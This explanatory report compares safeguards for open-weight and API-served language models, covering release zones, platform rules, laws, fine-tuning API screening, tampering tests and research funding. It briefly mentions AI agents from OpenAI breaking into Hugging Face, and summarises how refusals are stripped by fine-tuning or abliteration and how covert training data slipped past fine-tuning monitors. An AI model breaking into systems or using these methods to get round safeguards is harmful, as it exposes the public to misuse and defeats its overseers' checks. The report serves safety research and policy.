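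Tse and colleagues describe a similar scheme with three zones. A model in the green zone would have acceptable risks even with its safeguards stripped, so its developer can publish it. In the yellow zone, the developer might offer it first through an API or to approved researchers. In the red zone, the developer would suspend the release. They argue that an open model should trigger extra precautions at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because an open release can't be undone.

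Both sides can cite GLM-5.2. Hugging Face used it to help defend itself when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the company in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

People disagree about this partly because they have different harms in mind. A model that finds software flaws also helps the people who fix them, so releasing it openly has a large benefit to weigh against the risk. It is hard to think of a comparable benefit from releasing a model that will write threats to a stranger's children.

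### Spending on society's defences instead

An article in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world where anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It calls trying to keep such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should put less effort into mandating guardrails and more into tightening cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that most defences against misuse belong outside the model.

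These defences work against every attacker, including one who uses a closed model or no model at all. They also work regardless of which developer was careless. Faster software updates would help, as would checks by companies that make DNA to order, one of the measures Tse and colleagues mention for biology.

The usual reply is that refusals and other defences together prevent more attacks than either would alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better defences stop half of all attempted attacks and refusals deter 40% of would-be attackers from trying. Then 30% of the original attempts would succeed, compared with 50% with better defences alone. The benefit would be smaller if refusals mainly deterred the least skilled attackers, whom the other defences would have stopped anyway.

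Safeguards can also give the defences time to improve. Tse and colleagues treat a release as too risky when what the model makes possible exceeds what society can absorb, so a model that is too dangerous this year might be acceptable in two years. Even a safeguard that lasts six months could be worth having if hospitals and software companies use that time to strengthen their defences, though one that lasts 90 minutes is too brief to help.

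Society's defences also vary greatly between harms. They are promising for hacking, where people can fix the targeted systems. But when a student's classmates make fake nude images of her, taking the images down helps only after the damage has started. For that harm, it makes more sense to restrict the models and the sites that share them, though neither restriction is reliable.

### Platform rules in 2026

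Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. It doesn't ban all models with their refusals removed, and such a model isn't necessarily designed for any of those purposes. In early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 with a name that described it as a tool for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that several others with similar descriptions remained, including another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader. The company didn't answer questions about why it had treated them differently.

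A clause recorded in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) also lets the company use its judgement to moderate other content as the technology changes, with consent as "a core value". This gives it a clear basis for removing models that undress real people, but less guidance on a general-purpose model that never refuses.

GitHub, where people share the removal tools, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security research.

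Models removed from one site often reappear on another. Civitai, a site for image models, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people after changing its policy, and 404 Media later found some of them on Hugging Face. Still, a ban makes a model harder to find for people who don't know where to look. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals removing safeguards themselves is different from a major site distributing the results to everyone.

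### Laws on open releases and modified versions

The European Union has the most developed rules. Under a voluntary code of practice for complying with its AI Act, developers of open models that pose a "systemic risk" should test them, including against attacks, and report serious incidents. Someone who modifies a model can take on the legal duties of a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals might count as such a change, but these duties would be hard to enforce against someone who uploads a modified model anonymously.

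In the United States, a voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of some closed frontier models for hacking risks. According to The Next Web, the framework so far doesn't cover open models, which nobody can correct after release.

China's rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models but focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web. Guidance from a national standards committee goes further, asking developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and to tell people about the risks of what they download.

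Licences provide little extra protection. Some developers forbid harmful uses, but Tse and colleagues note that people often omit these terms when they upload altered versions. They also say it is unsettled who is responsible for harm from a modified model. A victim might blame the original developer, the person who removed the refusals, the site that hosted the modified model or the person who used it. Only the user has clearly done something that most countries already treat as a crime.

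## How research divides between API-served and open-weight models

Crusoe, a cloud-computing company, lets customers fine-tune an open-weight model of their choice on Crusoe's machines, using their own data. They can then pay Crusoe to run the new model, or download its weights and run it elsewhere, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). Crusoe can filter requests and close accounts while it runs the model, but it can't do either for a copy that a customer has downloaded. The weights are the same in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from the label "open-weight" which safeguards could work.

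### Three questions instead of two labels

Three questions are more useful than the labels "API-served" and "open-weight".

1. Who holds the weights? Whoever holds them can change them, and can remove any safeguard in them that isn't durable.
2. Who controls the computer that runs the model? That person or company decides whether to use classifiers, probes and logs.
3. Can anyone withdraw access? If so, somebody can still correct a mistake after release.

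The table applies them to five common cases.

| Case | Who holds the weights? | Who controls the computer? | Can anyone withdraw access? | Research it most needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The provider | The provider | Yes | Classifiers, probes, account monitoring, and refusals that resist cleverly worded requests |
| Fine-tuning API | The provider, but customers can change their own version | The provider | Yes | Checks on whole training sets and finished models, and refusals that survive fine-tuning |
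| Open model run by a hosting company | Anyone who wants them | The host | Only from that host's service | Cheap filters that hosts will adopt, and surveys of which hosts use them |
| Open model run by its user | The user, and anyone else who wants them | The user | No | Data filtering, durable refusals, and tests of what the model does after tampering |
| Stolen closed weights | The thief, as well as the developer | The thief | No | Security against theft, then the same weight-level safeguards as for an open model |

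Refusal research appears in some form in most rows. Refusals have to withstand only text input on an ordinary API, but on a private copy of the model they also have to withstand fine-tuning and abliteration.

Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement between these cases, "split deployment", in which the user's device runs some of a model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The user holds only part of the weights, so the developer can withdraw access by switching off the server. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and researchers don't yet understand how the difficulty of reconstruction grows with the size of the model and the share that stays hidden. The constant traffic between device and server also slows the model down.

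A developer could instead publish encrypted weights and keep the only means of preparing inputs for them. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but even the smaller gpt-oss model has 21 billion. Casper and colleagues treat both ideas as possible steps toward an open release.

### Stolen weights

A company that planned only for ordinary API use could be worse off than an open-weight developer if someone stole its weights. The thief could run the model without the classifiers and account controls that the company may have relied on for the most dangerous subjects. The company would also have had less reason to prepare the weights for use outside its servers.

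In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight large AI developers. Five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba) kept the weights of their best model private. For those models, theft or a leak is the main way an outsider could get a copy.

Preventing the theft of model weights is mostly a computer security problem, and it probably deserves priority over durable refusal. A group that could steal a frontier model could probably also fine-tune it, and current defences would delay the group only briefly. Refusals would matter more if the thieves then published the weights, because many of the people who downloaded them would lack the skills to fine-tune the model.

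Data filtering would also work against the thieves, but a company may want to sell help with biology to vetted laboratories. Shilov and colleagues' method, which confines a subject to a small set of weights, might offer a compromise. A company could serve most customers from a copy with those weights set to zero and guard the complete copy more closely. Shilov and colleagues tested the method only on a very small model, so it needs more research before a company could adopt it as a safeguard.

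### Why fine-tuning APIs sit in between

Customers of a fine-tuning API upload examples of the behaviour they want, and the provider trains a version of its model on those examples and runs it for them. The customer never receives the weights, but their examples determine how the weights change. The provider therefore faces the risk of harmful fine-tuning, as an open-weight developer does, but keeps most of the controls of an ordinary API. It can reject the training data, add refusals to it, test the finished model, filter its output and close the account.

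Providers commonly screen the training data. OpenAI rejects a dataset that contains too many examples that break its policies. Rejecting any dataset with a single flagged example would be stricter, but it would also turn away many honest customers. Suppose a checker wrongly flags one harmless example in 1,000. The chance that it flags at least one example in a harmless set of 1,000 is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

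so the provider would reject 63% of such datasets. (The error rate is invented.)

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that even a checker that judges every example correctly can let harmful training data through. They studied defences that judge one training example or one later exchange at a time, which they call "pointwise". They built training sets in which each example was an exchange that the provider's rules allowed and the original model could plausibly have produced. The harmful information lay in a pattern across the examples. Improving a pointwise checker can't solve this, because each example should pass.

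The team tried this on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and the fine-tuned model correctly answered 98% of harmful multiple-choice questions that it hadn't seen in training. They also built monitors stricter than OpenAI's screening of training data. These blocked between 66% and 77% of answers after two older covert attacks, but after the new attacks the model got at least 82% of the questions right without being blocked.

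The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions. Choosing one of four options conveys at most 2 bits, while a page of instructions contains thousands, so the results don't show that an attacker could get long explanations this way. Davies and colleagues expect the limit on pointwise checks to apply more generally, but they don't think their attack is the most practical one, and they say it doesn't increase short-term risk. They mainly argue that providers shouldn't depend on pointwise checks alone.

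They class the problem as a "diffuse threat", in which many actions are harmless individually but unacceptable together. For example, a programmer could sabotage a large program with many small flaws that are dangerous only in combination. The natural response is to examine many examples at once, but training sets can be very large, and a customer's later requests may include a lot of unrelated material. Such audits are expensive and tend to raise false alarms. The team also found that an attacker could make the pattern harder to spot in a sample of the data.

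Providers can reduce the danger by limiting which models customers can fine-tune. According to the Future of Life Institute, in late 2025 Anthropic allowed fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon. OpenAI allowed it for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini but not for GPT-5. Google allowed it for models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best at the time.

OpenAI has since begun closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and in July it excluded those that hadn't recently run a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, but their existing models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI models, on its own schedule. In February, before OpenAI's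 announcement, Microsoft (2026) planned to let customers train GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until it retired those models.

Fine-tuning APIs for closed models may therefore become less important, but services like Crusoe's raise a similar problem for open ones. A host that screens training data can protect honest customers from mistakes, but it can do less about dishonest ones, who can download the original model and train it elsewhere.

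Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer planning an open release could first offer an unrestricted fine-tuning API, watch what early users do with it, and use the results to decide whether and how to publish the weights. Users would have little reason to disguise harmful training data if nobody was going to reject it. However, an attacker might wait for the weights, so a trial period with no observed misuse wouldn't prove that a release was safe.

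### Findings that carry over

Research on one setting often helps with the other. For example, Cunningham and colleagues based the probes in Anthropic's classifiers on other researchers' earlier work on reading models' activations, some of it from 2016. Much of what outsiders know about activations comes from open models, so a project that maps how an open model represents harmful requests may produce a better external safeguard for a closed one, even if it doesn't make the open model's refusals more durable.

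Tests developed for open models can also help developers of closed models estimate their own risks. When testers look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, the worst answer they find is only a lower bound on the harm the model could do, because somebody else may find a more effective prompt. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a harsher test in which they changed the weights or activations directly, and compared the results with those of text-only attacks.

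Researchers tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct in which one of eight methods had suppressed hazardous biology knowledge to some degree. They attacked each version in 11 ways, five using only text and six tampering with the model, and measured how much each attack raised the version's score on the WMDP biology questions. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning raised the score at least as much as the best text-only attack.

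The team had chosen the text attacks itself, so it also needed to know whether the pattern held for attacks it hadn't planned for. The UK AI Security Institute ran a private attack whose details most of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 versions. That is a good record, but the supposedly cautious estimate was too low about 8% of the time.

The developer of a closed model could use fine-tuning to test it before launch. If the model can't do something dangerous even after fine-tuning, an outsider who can only send it prompts probably can't get it to do so either. The developer would have to run the test itself or give somebody else access to the weights. Tampering also needed less computing than the leading automated searches for text attacks, so the computing required gives developers little reason to skip the test.

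But the estimate can be far too high for a hosted model. Circuit breakers, one of the eight methods, give a striking example.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Accuracy on hazardous biology questions |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| With circuit breakers, no attack | 26% |
| With circuit breakers, best text-only attack | 28% |
| With circuit breakers, best tampering attack | 66% |

The safeguard appears very effective for an ordinary API, based on the 28% figure, but nearly worthless against tampering in an open release, based on the 66% figure. Both figures are correct, and a paper that reported only one could mislead developers working in the other setting.

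All 65 versions came from the same small model, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent tests would. The team also tried nine versions trained in different ways to refuse or comply. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than text-only attacks, but nine models were too few to show whether the success of one kind of attack reliably predicted the success of the other.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning open models on the outputs of well-safeguarded closed models can increase the open models' harmful capabilities.

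### What open-weight researchers still need to solve

Casper and colleagues sort their 16 open problems by stage of a model's life. The examples in the table are paraphrases.

| Stage | Number of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | For which kinds of harm does filtering work? |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | 3 | Can a model resist retrieving harmful information with a search tool? |
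| Testing after tampering | 4 | Which attacks do testers need to run, and which are redundant? |
| Staged release | 3 | How easily can attackers reconstruct the hidden part of a split model? |
| Tracing models after release | 3 | Can a hidden mark in the weights survive later changes? |

The choice between filtering and refusal depends partly on whether a filtered model can make up for missing knowledge by searching the internet. Human experts find answers in their own field more easily than novices do, so a model that never learned biology may also be worse at finding and combining papers about it. If so, filtering would still protect against a user who connected the model to the internet. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

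Tamper-resistant training might work better if developers simulated a wider range of attacks, ran the defence for much longer, or started it during a model's initial training. Methods applied after initial training may be unable to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge, in which case a developer would have to filter the training data from the start.

Tracing would help researchers study harm by helping to show which original models people alter and where the copies go, which download counts can't show. Researchers can already compare two sets of weights to see whether one probably came from the other. But doing this for all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and models made by merging several others are harder to trace.

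The list leaves out ordinary refusal training and the monitoring of fine-tuning APIs, but Casper and colleagues stress that the omissions don't reflect importance. The list suggests that ordinary refusal research needs a tampering test before anyone presents it as a solution for open models, but not that the research is a waste of time.

### What open-weight developers report doing

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten popular language models to find out what developers were doing about these problems. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025 that had released a model that year, and chose each one's most downloaded model. The set included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Microsoft's Phi-4.

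| Safeguard or test | Models whose developers reported it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Marking or tracing the model | 0 of 10 |

The six reports about training data were mostly short. Those for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 were at most three sentences long, and only IBM gave the subject its own section. Some of the six described adding safety examples late in training rather than removing dangerous material from the start, the method that has made filtered models hard to tamper with.

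Developers may do more than they report, and Casper and colleagues warn against reading the table as a scorecard. The table also covers only models released by October 2025. In 2026, Z.AI, which had reported none of these measures for GLM-4.5, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Still, the zero for tamper-resistant training fits other evidence. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers, seven of which had released the weights of at least one model, and recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for all seven.

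Several of the ten organisations, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, had also released guard models, so some open-model developers have worked on external safeguards but reported no work on making refusals durable.

### Why the incentives are weak

A company that hosts a model can see some misuse in its logs, and its customers and critics know whom to blame. Better classifiers can also let it sell access to a model that would otherwise be too risky to offer. An open-weight developer may never learn how people use a private copy, and most of the harm falls on strangers.

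Durable safeguards can also make the product worse. Businesses often choose open models because they can adapt them, and a defence against harmful training may interfere with useful training too. In experiments with TAR, the safeguards also reduced the model's general ability. A developer that accepted such a loss would be at a disadvantage against rivals that left the safeguards out.

Casper and colleagues conclude that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models. They think the work is also unattractive to researchers, because it is a risky investment and even a successful safeguard will resist only a limited amount of tampering. A researcher who improves a classifier can point to a large fall in successful attacks, but one who makes refusals survive 500 training steps instead of 50 may see someone break the safeguard within months.

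Some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to outsiders who test their safeguards in good faith, and some use licences or technical barriers that discourage such testing. Anyone with the weights can run the experiments in private, but a university may hesitate to publish the results.

There doesn't seem to be a public breakdown by funder of how much money goes to each setting, but the authorship of a few papers gives a rough idea. Everyone on the Constitutional Classifiers++ team worked at Anthropic. Che and colleagues came mostly from universities, nonprofits and the UK AI Security Institute, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety provided their computing. The institute's staff also contributed to Davies and colleagues' work on fine-tuning APIs and to the list of open problems, so at least one government body is paying for research in both settings.

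This suggests that companies will fund much of the work on external safeguards, and that public and charitable money matters more for tamper resistance. The sample is tiny, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are an important exception. But a funder deciding where a grant would make the most difference should ask what companies would do without it, as well as which problem is more important.

Governments and customers could strengthen the incentives by asking for the results of tampering tests before a release. They would first need a standard test because otherwise, as Casper and colleagues point out, developers could pass with superficial safeguards that resist whichever attack the tester chose. Open-weight developers might also decide that safeguards are in their own interest if the alternative is a public backlash or a ban on releases.

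### Do results on small models carry over?

Much of the academic evidence about refusal comes from models far smaller than the best open-weight ones. The largest models in the main TamperBench comparison had 8 billion parameters and those in the INSEP comparison had 14 billion, while GLM-5.3 has 320 billion. It is reasonable to question whether experiments on the small models predict anything about the large ones.

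Methods that remove safeguards from small models seem to work on large ones too, and there is little sign that size alone makes refusals durable. Arditi and colleagues found that one direction in a model's activations controlled refusal in models of up to 72 billion weights. Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards from Llama models of up to 405 billion weights, and Wallace and colleagues did the same to gpt-oss-120b. Covert fine-tuning also worked on both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini.

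The evidence on defences is much weaker. Researchers have demonstrated SEAM, INSEP and TAR only on fairly small models, and the results might not hold for large ones. A large model could have more ways to recover a suppressed behaviour, or could learn a forbidden subject from fewer examples. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether bigger models that learn more efficiently will need more extensive filtering.

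Some trends point the other way. The advantage of adding suppression to filtering grew from 3 times to 20 times as Glarou and Jaggi increased model size ninefold, from 113 million weights to 1.03 billion. GLM-5.3 is about 310 times the size of the larger of these models, and a trend can easily change over that range.

A failure on a small model should count for more than a success. If TAR can't protect an 8-billion-parameter model without ruining its general ability, its supporters need to explain why a larger one would be different. A success is a reason to try the method on larger models, preferably of several sizes, so researchers can see whether the benefit grows or shrinks with size.

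Cost need not always prevent this. Adding decoys to Llama 3 8B took about two minutes on a single processor. Even if a frontier model needed a thousand times as much computing, that would be a small fraction of the computing used to train it. Testing filtering properly, however, means training a large model from scratch, which usually only its developer can afford.

Small models also matter in themselves, because they are the ones most people can run at home and they are good enough to write threats or help with a scam. An experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model is direct evidence about those uses, but only indirect evidence about skilled hacking or specialist biology, where the largest models pose most of the danger.

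OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service may make the problem slightly worse. Davies and colleagues could study GPT-4o without its weights because OpenAI let customers train it. As such services close, outsiders will depend more on large open models, which are expensive to run, and on companies that choose to give them access.

### Two sample projects

A funder who can pay for only one project might have to choose between building a better classifier for prompts and developing refusals that survive harmless fine-tuning, such as training on a business's customer-service examples.

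| Case | Better prompt classifier | Refusals that survive harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Large benefit | Small benefit, when the provider itself trains the model further |
| Fine-tuning API | Some benefit, but it can miss patterns spread over many exchanges | Large benefit for honest customers |
| Open model run by a hosting company | Large benefit if the host uses it | Some benefit if customers fine-tune the model |
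| Open model run by its user | Benefit only if the user wants it | Large benefit for honest users who fine-tune, little against attackers |
| Stolen closed weights | None | Little, since the thief can use stronger methods |

Whether the classifier works depends on who controls the computer, not on whether the main model's weights are public. A good classifier could therefore protect customers of both Claude and a company that hosts GLM-5.3. The team should test it against people who can keep adjusting their prompts, and measure how many harmless requests it blocks in real traffic. If the funder mainly cares about private copies, this is the wrong project, because anyone running a private copy can turn off even an accurate classifier.

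For durable refusals, who can change the weights and why matters more than whether the model is open-weight or served through an API. The project would help a business that fine-tunes a downloaded open model without knowing that this can weaken its safeguards, and a provider whose customers make the same mistake through an API. In both cases, the person doing the training doesn't want to remove the refusals, so the safeguard can be useful even if it can't stop a determined attacker.

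A fair test would fine-tune the model on several harmless datasets and repeat each run with different random seeds. It would measure how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests, and how well it learned its new task. Hossain and colleagues provide shared tests that cover both harmless fine-tuning and deliberate attacks. The team should run both kinds of test and report the results separately, so that a business can see whether the safeguard prevents accidents and nobody mistakes that for protection against theft or deliberate misuse.

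The choice also depends on who else would fund the work. A company that sells access to its models already has good reason to build the classifier. The business with the customer-service model probably doesn't know it needs the other project, and the open model's developer may never hear that anything went wrong.
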